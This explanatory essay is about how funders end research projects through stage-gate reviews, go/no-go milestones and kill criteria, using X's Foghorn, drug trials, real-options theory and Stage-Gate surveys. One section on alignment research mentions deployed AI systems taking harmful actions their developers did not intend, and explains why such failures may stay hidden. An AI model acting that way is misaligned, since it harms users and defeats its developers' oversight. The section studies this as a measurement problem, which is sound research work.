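# Stage-gate reviews, go/no-go milestones and the Heilmeier questions as models for ending research projects

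## What is a scheduled kill decision?

A scheduled kill decision is a review, held on a date set in advance, at which the people who control a project's money can end the project. Drug companies hold these reviews between clinical trials, research agencies between funding periods, and venture investors between investment rounds. The aim is to avoid spending the whole budget on work that will fail, but a review may also stop work that would have succeeded.

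Project Foghorn, an attempt to turn seawater into carbon-neutral liquid fuel, is a small, well-documented example. It ran at X, the laboratory for speculative technology owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, its former lead, Hannun (2016), recalls that the team agreed at the start to end the project unless, within five years, the fuel could be produced for no more than $5 per gallon of gasoline equivalent. The team worked backwards from a retail price of $8 a gallon, which would have been competitive in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, and subtracted $3 for marketing, distribution and profit.

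The Foghorn team then had to decide twice whether to continue. In early 2014 the team and its partner PARC, a research company, built a prototype that made methanol out of seawater. According to X's project page, *Foghorn*, one worry at that point was mineral deposits on the membranes that extract carbon dioxide, and several more prototypes dealt with the problem. The project continued. By August 2015 the cost model showed how the fuel could reach $8 to $16 a gallon, and the team still had no cheap source of hydrogen. The most promising way to make hydrogen looked likely to need more than five years and a lot of capital. Hannun ended the project in January 2016.

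A *stage* is a stretch of work with its own budget and its own question. A *gate* is the scheduled review between stages, where the people who control the money decide whether the project continues, changes, waits or ends. *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016) describes the stages at X. A project first gets a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to find the idea's biggest risks. A couple of people then spend a few months building prototypes. After that, the project spends about a year in a unit called Foundry, where X expects to kill half the projects.

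A *go/no-go milestone* is a result, agreed in advance, that a project must reach by a set date to receive its next funding. X's balloon-internet project, Loon, had an early milestone of this general kind: its balloons had to stay up for three months. A *kill criterion* is an observation, written down beforehand, that will end the project if it occurs. For Foghorn, it was a cost model with no route to $5 in five years. When results are unclear, a team working to a milestone gets no more money because it can't show that it reached the milestone, while a team working to a kill criterion carries on because the criterion hasn't been met.

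X fixed Foghorn's number and time horizon at the start, though its published accounts mention no fixed review dates. Government funders tend to be stricter about review dates. At the US Department of Energy's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy, each project has at least one milestone a quarter and one go/no-go decision point in every budget period of 12 to 18 months, according to the office's guide for award recipients (EERE 2020). The agreement sets measurable criteria and a way to verify them. After the review, the office may continue the funding, redirect the work, withhold the money until more data or funds arrive, or discontinue the project. The decision is at the office's discretion, so a missed milestone may end the project but does not have to.

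These practices are older than X. NASA adopted phased project planning in the 1960s, which required fresh approval before each phase of a space project. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defense research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for proposed programs. The last question, as listed on DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* page, asks for mid-term and final "exams". Robert Cooper developed Stage-Gate for new industrial products in the 1980s and was still calling for "gates with teeth" two decades later in *Perspective* (Cooper, 2008). Drug development had meanwhile settled into trial phases of increasing size and cost, each of which gives the company a natural point to stop.

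### Right and wrong kills

A review has four possible outcomes, two of which are errors. A *false kill* stops a project that would have succeeded, and a *false pass* continues one that will fail. The numbers in the table below come from a simulation in *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017). The simulation assumes that 100 drugs enter phase II, the mid-sized trials that test whether a drug works in patients, and that 25 of the drugs work. Each trial has a 50% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 5% chance of passing one that does not.

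| | The idea would have succeeded | The idea would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The review stops it** | False kill: 12.5 | Right kill: 71.3 |
| **The review continues it** | Right pass: 12.5 | False pass: 3.8 |

On these assumptions, the gate removes 95% of the useless drugs but also half of the working ones. The large confirmatory trials of phase III then lose another 2.4, so 14.9 of the 25 working drugs never reach patients. These are modelled figures, not counts of real drugs, and the model assumes that every negative trial ends development, which Burt and colleagues concede is not always true. A company that continued after a weak but encouraging result would lose fewer working drugs. Still, small early trials, which are common, produce an imbalance in this direction.

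The two errors harm different people. A false pass costs the sponsor up to several hundred million dollars if the drug goes all the way through phase III. It also exposes trial participants to a treatment that does not help them and delays any back-up drug. With a false kill, the company loses a product that might have earned billions, and patients unknowingly lose a drug they would have taken.

A false pass goes on to a bigger test, which usually exposes it. False kills are rarely seen, because a stopped project produces no further results and its record looks the same whether or not stopping it was right. Burt and colleagues describe the burden of false kills as mostly hypothetical for this reason. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of why companies abandon or revive drugs, reports the same asymmetry in managers' decisions. It adds that a negative result for one drug can lower the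 value managers put on others in its class, so one false kill may cause more. An organisation that learns only from the mistakes it can see will tend to make its gates stricter, whether or not they need to be.

Companies occasionally re-examine a project they have ended. In December 2011 AstraZeneca announced that olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, would not enter phase III. According to Medthority's *Olaparib (AstraZeneca) will not proceed to Phase III in Ovarian Cancer* (2011), the company had reviewed an interim analysis of a phase II trial. The drug had delayed the progress of the disease but had not lengthened patients' lives overall. The company later re-examined the data for patients with inherited BRCA mutations and restarted development for them (Pink Sheet, 2014). When it revived the drug in 2013, it reversed a $285 million write-down (Pink Sheet, 2013). An advisory panel's vote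 in June 2014 was unfavourable (Fortune, 2014), but the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug that December.

The company clearly came to regret stopping olaparib, but it is less clear that the reviewers in 2011 misread their evidence. They asked whether the drug prolonged life across the whole trial, and it apparently did not. It would have been better to ask about a subgroup. The error became visible only because the trial had already collected the data needed to check. A project that stops at the prototype leaves much less to re-examine.

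### Sunk cost and the calendar

Money already spent is a *sunk cost*. No decision can recover it, so it has no bearing on whether to continue. Suppose a project has used $9 million and needs $2 million more. The funder should stop if the finished result would be worth $1 million, but continue if it would be worth $5 million, even though the project as a whole would then lose $6 million. People who talk about killing projects sometimes forget that ignoring sunk cost can favour continuing.

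In practice, the pressure is mostly to continue. Hannun had expected the decision to hurt after two years of full-time work, but she was surprised by how hard it was to tell when a flaw was fatal, since there is always a slim chance of a breakthrough soon. She concluded that the decision to stop almost always rests on probability rather than certainty. Obi Felten, who led Foundry at X, describes inertia as a second obstacle: the longer a project runs, the more other opportunities the organisation has given up by the time it stops.

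Writing the criterion early helps because the team is then, as Hannun puts it, relatively clear-headed and has little money or emotion invested. If the team waits for bad news before deciding how bad is too bad, it already knows which answer will save the project.

Setting the date of a review in advance also matters. A review that waits for trouble depends on somebody reporting it, and the people best placed to notice trouble are usually those whose jobs depend on the project. A scheduled review happens even when everything looks fine, which is when some doomed projects most need one. *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016) illustrates this with a parable about somebody who must train a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. They are tempted to build the pedestal first, because the boss will soon ask for an update and a pedestal is something to show. But a finished pedestal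 is no evidence that the monkey can be trained, and it gives nobody a reason to call a review.

Scheduling can also change what happens if nobody acts. Under the EERE rules, the recipient gets federal money beyond the decision point only if it submits a continuation application and the contracting officer approves it in writing, so funding stops if nobody does anything. In a project without gates, funding continues by default, and anyone who wants to end the project has to raise the issue.

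A criterion set in advance can become outdated, whereas a decision made when trouble appears at least uses current information. Foghorn's team based its threshold on fuel prices when it began. Greentech Media reports that after two years the fuel looked likely to cost about $15 a gallon, while gasoline had fallen towards $3. The old threshold and the new prices both favoured stopping, so the team didn't have to choose between them. If oil had become much more expensive instead, a rigid team would have killed the project because of an outdated threshold.

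The number did not make the choice automatic either. The project ended about five months after the August 2015 estimate, and Hannun describes the team looking at its cost figures and asking whether persistence was the mark of all great innovators. She credits the early criterion and the cost model with settling the matter. Her account makes it plausible that setting a criterion early helps a team stop, but it does not measure the effect, and it is one participant's account of a single project, published on the website of an organisation proud of the method.

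### Three questions in one meeting

Reviewers at a gate often ask whether a project is "doing well", which combines three different questions: whether the work is on schedule, whether the idea will succeed, and whether success would still be worth having.

For Foghorn, the questions about progress, success and worth had different answers. Progress was good, since the team built its working prototype in early 2014 and then solved the membrane problem. On success, the project's lead said in a 2016 press report, preserved by News Sniffer, that the $5 goal could probably be met, but in something more like 15 to 20 years. As for worth, cheap gasoline was shrinking the market for any substitute. A page by X (2021) lists cost as the "cause of death" but calls the technical results promising. X wanted products within five to ten years, and Hannun adds that it was poorly suited to specialised hydrogen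 research. A funder with a longer horizon could rationally have continued on the same evidence.

A kill therefore applies to a project and a particular funder, and only sometimes to the idea. X published Foghorn's results hoping that others would continue the work. According to X's *Moonshot Compost*, the project contributed to two later clean-energy projects at X and helped start the company Ebb Carbon.

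The three questions need different evidence. A milestone table shows whether the project is on schedule. Testing whether the idea works takes an experiment with *predictive validity*, meaning that its result tracks the outcome that matters, and a project can meet every deadline without running one. To judge whether the result is still wanted, reviewers have to look outside the project at prices, rivals and users' current needs. Reviewers who confuse these questions can end a project with a sound idea because it is late, or continue a punctual one whose result nobody wants any more. EERE may discontinue an award for insufficient progress, a change in strategic direction, or lack of funds. Only the first reason concerns the progress of the work, so a list of discontinued projects is not a reliable record of which ideas failed.

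### Where the final result stays out of sight

An *alignment program* is a funded line of research meant to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Researchers test their methods on current systems, but much of the work aims at more capable systems that don't exist yet. A good result now is therefore often only indirect evidence that a method will work on those future systems.

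In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why alignment is hard to measure directly. The outcome that matters is whether a deployed system takes harmful actions its developers did not intend, and nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious damage to find out. Researchers instead use proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker and safer models. They then have to judge how far the results apply to deployed systems, and experts can disagree about that. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a study that used AI systems to find remedies for ten known failures. The paper acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and its experiments left open whether the gains would survive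 extensive further training on other tasks.

In drug development, phase III catches most false passes, at great expense but before the drug goes on sale. An alignment program has no equivalent large, safe, final trial. A method that works on today's models but fails on later ones may keep passing reviews until a deployed system misbehaves, so a false pass can stay hidden, just as a false kill does. The reviewers' judgment is also harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues include deciding which research directions are worth pursuing among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

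## When is a review that can stop a project worth its cost?

A review is worth its cost only if its result could change what the funder does. If the funder would continue even after a failed test, or stop even after a pass, the test is not worth paying for. After a failed test, the funder should ignore money already spent and stop if the chance that the project will still succeed, multiplied by the payoff, is less than the remaining cost.

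### A worked example

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success and would pay $100 million if it succeeded. The first stage costs $5 million and the second costs $25 million. A funder who commits to both stages at the start expects to lose $10 million (0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10), so the project isn't worth starting.

Now suppose that stage one ends with a test that 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones pass. Out of 100 such projects, 20 are good and 80 are bad, so 18 good projects and 24 bad ones pass. A project that passes therefore has an 18 in 42 chance of success, about 43%, and continuing it has an expected return of 43 for a cost of 25. Only 2 of the 58 projects that fail the test are good. Continuing one of those has a 3.4% chance of success and an expected return of 3.4 for the same cost, so the funder should stop. Over all 100 projects, the funder spends 500 on stage one and 1,050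 on stage two, and collects 1,800. That is an average gain of 2.5 per project, compared with a loss of 10 without the test.

A weaker test can be useless. If 60% of good projects and 50% of bad ones pass, a pass raises the chance of success only from 20% to 23%. Continuing is then worth 23 but still costs 25, so the funder would have to stop after either result. It would be better not to start, even if the test were free.

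The size of the payoff matters as much as the quality of the test. If success pays 1,000, a project that has failed the better test is worth 0.034 × 1,000, or about 34. That exceeds the remaining cost of 25, so the funder should continue. Stopping the projects that fail the test would lower the expected value from 170 to 164.5, because the savings on bad projects are smaller than the loss from stopping two good ones in every hundred.

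| Payoff | Run both stages regardless | Stop if the test fails | Best plan | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −14 | −1.1 | Don't start | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | 2.5 | Use the test | 2.5 |
| 150 | 0 | 11.5 | Use the test | 11.5 |
| 400 | 50 | 56.5 | Use the test | 6.5 |
| 725 | 115 | 115 | Either | 0 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 164.5 | Ignore the test | 0 |

The last column shows the most that the funder should pay for the test, on top of the 5 that stage one costs. The test is worth most at a payoff of 150, where a funder without it would do equally well by running the whole project or turning it down, and it is worth nothing at payoffs above 725.

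Some research funders may well be in the bottom row. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few projects produce most of the returns to innovation, so one success can justify many failures. But the payoff is usually a guess, often made by someone who wants the project to continue, and a big enough guess can justify continuing after any failed test. A funder with very large possible payoffs needs a test that rarely fails a good project. If the test in the example failed 1% of good projects instead of 10%, the funder should stop projects that fail it when the payoff is below about 7,000.

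The date of the test also matters, because the remaining cost shrinks as the work goes on. Suppose the project fails the same test after the funder has spent 22 of the 25 for stage two. The project is still worth 3.4 and finishing it costs only 3 more, so the funder should finish it. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs, and this is one way it can arise. A late review will stop few projects, even if the reviewers have no attachment to them.

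Extra reviews may make people slower to end a project, even though a perfectly rational funder could only benefit from them, apart from their cost. In an online game reported in Long (2018), *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions*, the more often participants reviewed a simulated project with several stages, the longer they put off abandoning it. This was a game with a single decision-maker, so it is weak evidence of how often a real research agency should hold reviews, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra gate is harmless.

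### Better tests or more candidates?

A useful test differs from a useless one in its predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that drug companies have paid too little attention to it. They start with the puzzle of why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while the tools for finding drugs became vastly faster and cheaper.

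Their model treats drug development as a series of gates. Passing a gate multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by the share of good candidates that pass, divided by the share of bad ones that pass. In the worked example, the odds begin at 1 to 4. The better test multiplies them by 0.9/0.3, which gives 3 to 4, and the weak test multiplies them by 0.6/0.5, for 1.2 to 4.

Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity as the correlation between a test's scores and the final outcome, such as regulatory approval. Over much of the range they modelled, raising this correlation by 0.1 (e.g. from 0.4 to 0.5) improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. With a poor test, the top scorers are mostly candidates that happen to do well on that test. Testing more candidates or making the test stricter therefore raises the scores of those selected without finding many better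 drugs.

Several mediocre tests together don't work as well as one good test either. In one set of runs, a tenth of the candidates were good, and each test alone would pass a tenth of them. The correlations in the table apply both between each test and the outcome and between the tests. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Tests in series | Correlation | Candidates screened per good one found | Share of good candidates kept |
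|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14% |

The share of good candidates among those that passed was also higher with the single strong test than with either series. An additional test can even make decisions worse if its scores correlate strongly with those of an earlier test but only weakly with the final outcome. For example, two animal models of a disease may give similar results because they share a flaw. A surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, carries a similar risk.

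These results come from a simulation. It makes Scannell and Bosley's hypothesis that falling predictive validity explains much of the rise in drug costs plausible, but can't confirm it. The figures apply to early research, where good candidates are rare, and the conclusions would differ for late trials in which many candidates work. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that many people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in correlation as small or unknowable, and companies never directly measure most of the correlations in the model. A funder may therefore not be able to tell a useful test from a useless one until it has let some projects that failed the test continue and seen what happened to them.

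### Which test should come first?

Many projects have to pass several tests, and failing any of them ends the work, so the order of the tests affects the average cost. Suppose test A costs 4 and half of all projects fail it, while test B costs 2 and a tenth fail it. Starting with A costs an average of 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 per project. Starting with B costs 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, even though B is cheaper, because nine in ten projects would still go on to A.

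The general rule is to divide each test's cost by its probability of failure and start with the lowest result. Here A scores 4/0.5 = 8 and B scores 2/0.1 = 20. To see why this works, write c for a test's cost and q for its probability of failure:

- A first costs c(A) + (1 − q(A)) × c(B).
- B first costs c(B) + (1 − q(B)) × c(A).

The first total is smaller exactly when c(A)/q(A) is smaller than c(B)/q(B). With more than two tests, the planner can use the same comparison to decide whether to swap any two adjacent tests. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane independently found the rule in the 1960s.

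Teller's advice to train the monkey before building the pedestal follows from this rule. Building the pedestal almost never fails, so its cost divided by its probability of failure is very large even if the pedestal is cheap.

The rule requires independent tests. If a project that fails one test is also likely to fail another, the planner has to consider how each result changes the odds of passing the rest. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews a proof that finding the best order is then NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works, although one method guarantees a cost of no more than four times the minimum.

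Planners also rarely know the exact failure rates. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) assumes they know only a range for each test, and looks for the order with the lowest cost under the least favourable rates in those ranges. But a rough estimate is often enough. In the example, A should go first as long as more than 20% of projects fail it.

### When there is no news until the breakthrough

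Some research, such as the search for a mathematical proof, may produce nothing to test until it succeeds. The lack of results is still evidence against the idea, because a good idea would have had a chance to produce something by now.

Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a model of this situation. The idea is either good or bad. If it is good, a breakthrough arrives at an average rate of λ per year of work, and if it is bad, a breakthrough never comes. Let p0 be the probability at the start that the idea is good. After t years without a breakthrough, the probability has fallen to

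p = p0 e^(−λt) / (p0 e^(−λt) + 1 − p0).

The numerator is the probability that the idea is good but has been unlucky so far, and the denominator is that probability plus the probability that the idea is bad.

If a breakthrough brings a single payoff and ends the project, another year of work is worth roughly λ × p × payoff, where p is the probability that the idea is good and λ is the yearly rate of breakthroughs if it is. The team should stop when this value falls to the yearly cost. For example, with p0 = 0.5, λ = 0.5 a year, a payoff of 20 and a cost of 2 a year, the work initially earns an expected 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5 a year. The probability that the idea is good drops to 38% after one year without a breakthrough and 27% after two. It reaches 20% after about 2.8 years, when the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 a year. The team should stop then, even though nothing in particular has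 gone wrong, so a deadline can be a reasonable kill criterion for a project that has no other milestones.

The team should be more patient if a breakthrough would lead to a stream of further returns. Cripps and colleagues compare a risky project of this kind with a safe one. Suppose the safe project earns 1 a year, the risky one would average 2 a year if it were good, λ is again 0.5, and the discount rate is 10%. Somebody who looked only at current expected earnings would give up on the risky project when the probability that it was good fell to 50%. Under their formula, the best stopping point is about 14%.

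In the simple model, the best stopping time depends heavily on the team's initial optimism. With p0 = 0.3 instead of 0.5, the team should stop after 1.1 years. But stopping also frees the team to do something else, which changes the calculation. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, assume that the only alternative is to look for another project. As they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the best stopping time then hardly depends on the probability of success, provided this is below about 50%. It depends on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones usually produce results. An organisation can estimate both speeds from its own records more easily than it can estimate the chance that a new idea is right.

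λ may also be unknown. If several approaches to a problem have failed, they may all have been bad, or the problem may be so hard that even a good approach takes a long time. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, shows that the best strategy then alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. When the difficulty is known, the best strategy never returns to an abandoned approach. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a year without success is weaker evidence against the approach that the team dropped first. A funder therefore has a good reason to keep the notes and data from a stopped project.

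### The option to stop, and whether anyone uses it

In the worked example, the funder pays 5 for stage one and gets the right, but not the obligation, to spend 25 on stage two. Economists call this a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The right is worth 7.5 and costs 5, which leaves the gain of 2.5. Committing the whole budget at the start would be worth −10, so being able to stop later, known as the *abandonment option*, is worth 12.5.

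The idea came from finance. In 1977, Myers proposed that a company's value includes its opportunities to invest later as well as the assets it already has, as McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow recount in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. Mitchell and Hamilton applied this to industrial research in 1988, arguing that a company should treat exploratory research as the price of an option and not demand a calculated return on it. McGrath's *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* (1997) added that a company can make an option more valuable through its own further investments.

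Huchzermeier and Loch showed in 2001 that uncertainty adds nothing to the value of being able to stop a project if it clears up only after the company has made its decision. With the weak test in the worked example, the project was just as uncertain as before, but the funder learned too little to act on. Managers often overlook this condition when they take from this literature the lesson that uncertainty is good for research, since the company keeps the gains and can walk away from the losses.

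In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) raised a more basic objection. The owner of a financial option sees a market price that they can't influence, and the option expires on a fixed date. A research project usually has neither. Missing a target doesn't prove that the team would have missed it with more time and money, or that the technology would fail in another market. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". The team can always propose a new use or technical route, which may be sensible, so no one ever decides to stop.

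They add that people inside the company see the decision differently. An executive with many projects holds a collection of options and can let one go without much consequence, but the manager of a single project has only that one, and their career may suffer if it ends. Managers at one technology company spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept extending.

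In the worked example, continuing with failed projects turns the gain of 2.5 into a loss of 10. If the funder continues with only one failed project in five, the whole gain disappears. An options calculation that assumes prompt stopping can therefore justify starting projects that the company should have refused.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the target market, the technical approach and the deadline in advance. They accept that a team under such rules may have to drop a promising discovery that lies outside its original plan. They conclude that real options suit investments with well-defined possibilities, such as overseas factories and licences, better than open-ended development of new technology.

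McGrath and colleagues replied in the same journal issue that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a company can also delay, resize or redirect a project. They object to rigid criteria because the company writes them when it knows least and may later learn that they were wrong. Publicly stating a spending limit or having different people start and evaluate a project can also make stopping easier.

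McGrath and colleagues describe a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. On McGrath's advice, the team started with small markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later closed the venture as a separate business and turned the project into a complement to one of its existing units. McGrath and colleagues present this as evidence that staged spending makes it easier to change direction. A sceptic could answer that the project survived by becoming something else, as Adner and Levinthal predicted.

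In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as merely a problem of implementation. They have a point, since a reviewer can't tell from a list of good management practices whether a team's new plan reflects learning or an unwillingness to stop. But changing direction isn't always a way to avoid stopping. In one part of Wu's model, an investor funds an entrepreneur in return for a share of the payoff, and the entrepreneur stays with each approach too long and tries new ones too rarely. A reviewer can take both arguments into account by judging a redefined project as a new proposal, with its own odds, payoff and remaining cost, against other uses of the money.

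The available evidence doesn't settle how often companies let these options expire. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, found that drug companies' patents fit the logic of real options, but they were studying why companies start new lines of research. Adner and Levinthal had asked for data on how companies end them. They argued that a company that really manages its projects as options should abandon more of them, and sooner, than other companies do.

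## How does Stage-Gate work in industry, and does it help?

Many large companies now use some version of Stage-Gate, Robert Cooper's method for managing new products.

### From idea to launch

The current version, as Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, describes it, begins with a search for ideas and then has five stages:

1. **Concept.** The team takes a quick look at the market and the technology, mostly from existing information.
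2. **Business case.** It interviews customers, studies whether the company can make the product, and writes a product definition, a financial forecast and a plan.
3. **Development.** It builds a working prototype and designs the production process.
4. **Testing and validation.** Customers try the product and the factory does trial runs.
5. **Launch.** The company starts full production and sales, and later reviews the results.

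A gate comes before each stage. The gatekeepers are senior managers from several departments who control the people and money that the next stage needs. On larger projects, the business's leadership team often takes over at gate 3, just before development, when spending starts to rise steeply.

The team receives a list of *deliverables* to bring to the gate, such as test results and a financial forecast. The gatekeepers then apply two kinds of criteria. *Must-meet* criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product would be legal, and a single "no" is enough to stop the project or send it back. The gatekeepers score the project on *should-meet* criteria, which it can meet to varying degrees, such as having an advantage over rival products.

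The meeting should end in a decision. "Go" approves the plan, budget and staff for the next stage and sets the date of the next gate. "Kill" ends all work and spending. "Hold" makes a sound project wait, usually because better ones need the same people. "Recycle" sends the team back to finish or improve its deliverables. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, add a "conditional go", which depends on a later event or on the team completing a key action.

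### Scoring a project

Suppose that a team wants to develop a quieter industrial pump. The pump has passed every must-meet criterion at gate 3, and the gatekeepers now score it from 0 to 10 on four should-meet criteria. The company requires a weighted average of at least 6. (The weights, scores and threshold are invented, but most of the criteria are typical.)

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
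|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over rival products | 30% | 8 | 2.40 |
| Attractiveness of the market | 25% | 7 | 1.75 |
| Fit with the company's skills | 20% | 6 | 1.20 |
| Technical feasibility | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **6.35** |

The pump passes, and the gatekeepers approve it if the engineers it needs are free. If a project that scored 7 needs the same engineers, the gatekeepers put the pump on hold. If the pump's technical score had been 2 instead of 4, its total would have been 5.85 and the gatekeepers would have killed it.

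Adding up scores lets a strength make up for a weakness, which isn't always sensible. The pump with a technical score of 2 would still pass if its team persuaded the gatekeepers to give the market a 9, although a better market doesn't make the pump easier to build. A company can prevent this by making a minimum technical score a must-meet criterion.

The scores also need to predict success. In Pragmatic Marketing's *The Next Stage for Stage-Gate*, Cooper argues for scorecards because certain project profiles correlate strongly with success. A company can test its own scorecard by comparing old scores with later sales, but only if it reviews products after launch. For *New Product Development Processes in The Australian FMCG Industry*, Davis, Chelliah and Minter (2014) interviewed seven managers at National Foods, which had adopted a process based on Stage-Gate. The managers said that post-launch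 reviews often didn't happen. One said that projects usually fell short of their business case, so people were reluctant to find out why. Without these reviews, a company has little way of knowing whether its gates select the right projects.

### Where the method came from, and what Cooper changed

Cooper started from research on why some new products succeed and others fail. In *New Products*, he reports that the market and technical homework done before development was strongly correlated with a project's outcome, yet companies typically spent little on it. He also observed teams behind very successful products and mapped what they did. The correlations are stronger evidence than these observations, because studying only successful teams can't show that unsuccessful ones worked differently.

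Cooper first used the term "stage-gate" in print in 1988, and *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the method to managers. Baxter and colleagues point out that the early version was modelled on manufacturing, with quality control between production steps. By Cooper's account, NASA's phase reviews checked only whether a project was ready to continue, while his gates also checked whether it was still worth the money.

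Cooper has revised the method repeatedly. In the 1990s he conceded that existing gated processes were too slow and bureaucratic, and proposed more flexible ones with conditional approvals. In 2008 he called for "gates with teeth" but also for less paperwork. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a division of Johnson & Johnson, cut its gate documents from 90 pages to fewer than five, according to Cooper and Edgett.

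Smaller projects now often go through fewer gates. Cooper's "Lite" version is for product modifications, and his "XPress" version is for very small changes, such as a request from one customer. Lion Nathan, an Australian drinks company, used five gates for completely new products and three for line extensions and other low-risk projects.

Another change came from agile development, a way of writing software in short "sprints" of one to four weeks that each end with something to show. The hybrid version keeps the gates, but teams work in sprints within the stages. Cooper and Sommer use the toy company LEGO as an example and list faster development and a better response to customers among the benefits, but say the hybrid still needs much research.

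In the latest proposal, *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) want projects to continue by default. Gatekeepers would ask whether there is a good reason *not* to continue. If there isn't, the project would get a conditional go and the team would run quick tests to check the decision. Cooper and Zhao argue that people are bad at predicting which products will succeed, and that AI has made prototyping and testing much faster.

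This should reduce false kills but allow more false passes. It makes sense when the next step is cheap and informative, but much less sense when the next step is building a factory. Cooper and Zhao recognise the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", and suggest that gatekeepers watch a live dashboard and call a review when the figures worsen. They found no existing dashboard that does this for new products.

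They report no trial of the proposal. They claim that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, citing a survey by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA). But the main results of that survey put the success rate of new products at 59.6%.

### Do businesses with good gates do better?

Cooper and Edgett's benchmarking study is the main evidence for particular gate practices. In 2011 they sent a questionnaire to members of a benchmarking organisation who were interested in product innovation, and to the mailing list of their own Product Development Institute. They kept 211 responses. Each respondent rated their own business from 0 to 10 on three measures: the profitability of new products relative to research spending, performance against sales objectives, and performance against profit objectives. The "best performers" scored at least 7 on two of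 these and at least 4 on the third. The "worst performers" scored 3 or less on at least two.

| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined process from idea to launch | 90% | 44.4% |
| Staff really use the process | 60% | 18.5% |
| Process helps teams get resources | 70% | 23.1% |
| Written go/kill criteria for each gate | 85% | about 25% |
| Objective, fact-based gate decisions | just over 50% | 14.8% |

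In about half of the businesses, gate meetings served mainly as project updates and didn't produce decisions. It was also common in about half for gatekeepers to miss meetings and for meetings to be cancelled. Many companies that say they have gates may therefore hold few meetings that could end a project.

The differences in the table are large, and Cooper and Edgett report that they are statistically significant. But the groups were apparently very small. The published percentages fit 20 best performers and 27 worst (85% is 17 out of 20, and 44.4% is 12 out of 27), so a figure for the best performers would change by 15 points if three of them had answered differently.

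A bigger problem with the design is that the same person usually judged both the results and the process. Somebody who thinks their business is doing well will probably also describe its meetings as objective and useful. Answers about written criteria are less open to this bias, because the criteria either exist or they don't. Even there, success may come first, because a profitable business has the time and staff to run a careful process. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations, and it can't show whether a business was right to kill the projects it did.

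Cooper and Edgett also had a commercial interest in Stage-Gate. They founded Stage-Gate International, which sells services based on the method, and Edgett was its chief executive at the time. The company owns the US trademark, and Cooper owns the Canadian and European ones. This makes independent surveys more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

The PDMA's survey is larger, and its results are less favourable to Stage-Gate in particular. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, analysed responses from 651 firms in 37 countries, collected during the pandemic. They, too, relied on firms' own reports to separate the "Best" from the "Rest". Of the Best, 40.0% used a cross-functional stage-gate process, compared with 35.2% of the Rest. Chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups of 215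 and 421 firms.

Having a formal process mattered more than which process it was. The table shows how many users of each process were among the Best, calculated from Knudsen and colleagues' counts.

| Process | Firms | Share among the Best |
|---|---|---|
| Agile, iterative | 101 | 47% |
| Functional phase review | 134 | 40% |
| Cross-functional stage-gate | 234 | 37% |
| Informal or no standard process | 167 | 17% |

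Cooper says that phase review, unlike his own method, lacks real go/kill decisions. If the surveyed firms understood "phase review" the same way, their answers are no evidence that a formal process is useful because it can kill projects. But the Best reported more willingness to make kill decisions than the Rest. Knudsen and colleagues say that their analysis can't establish causes.

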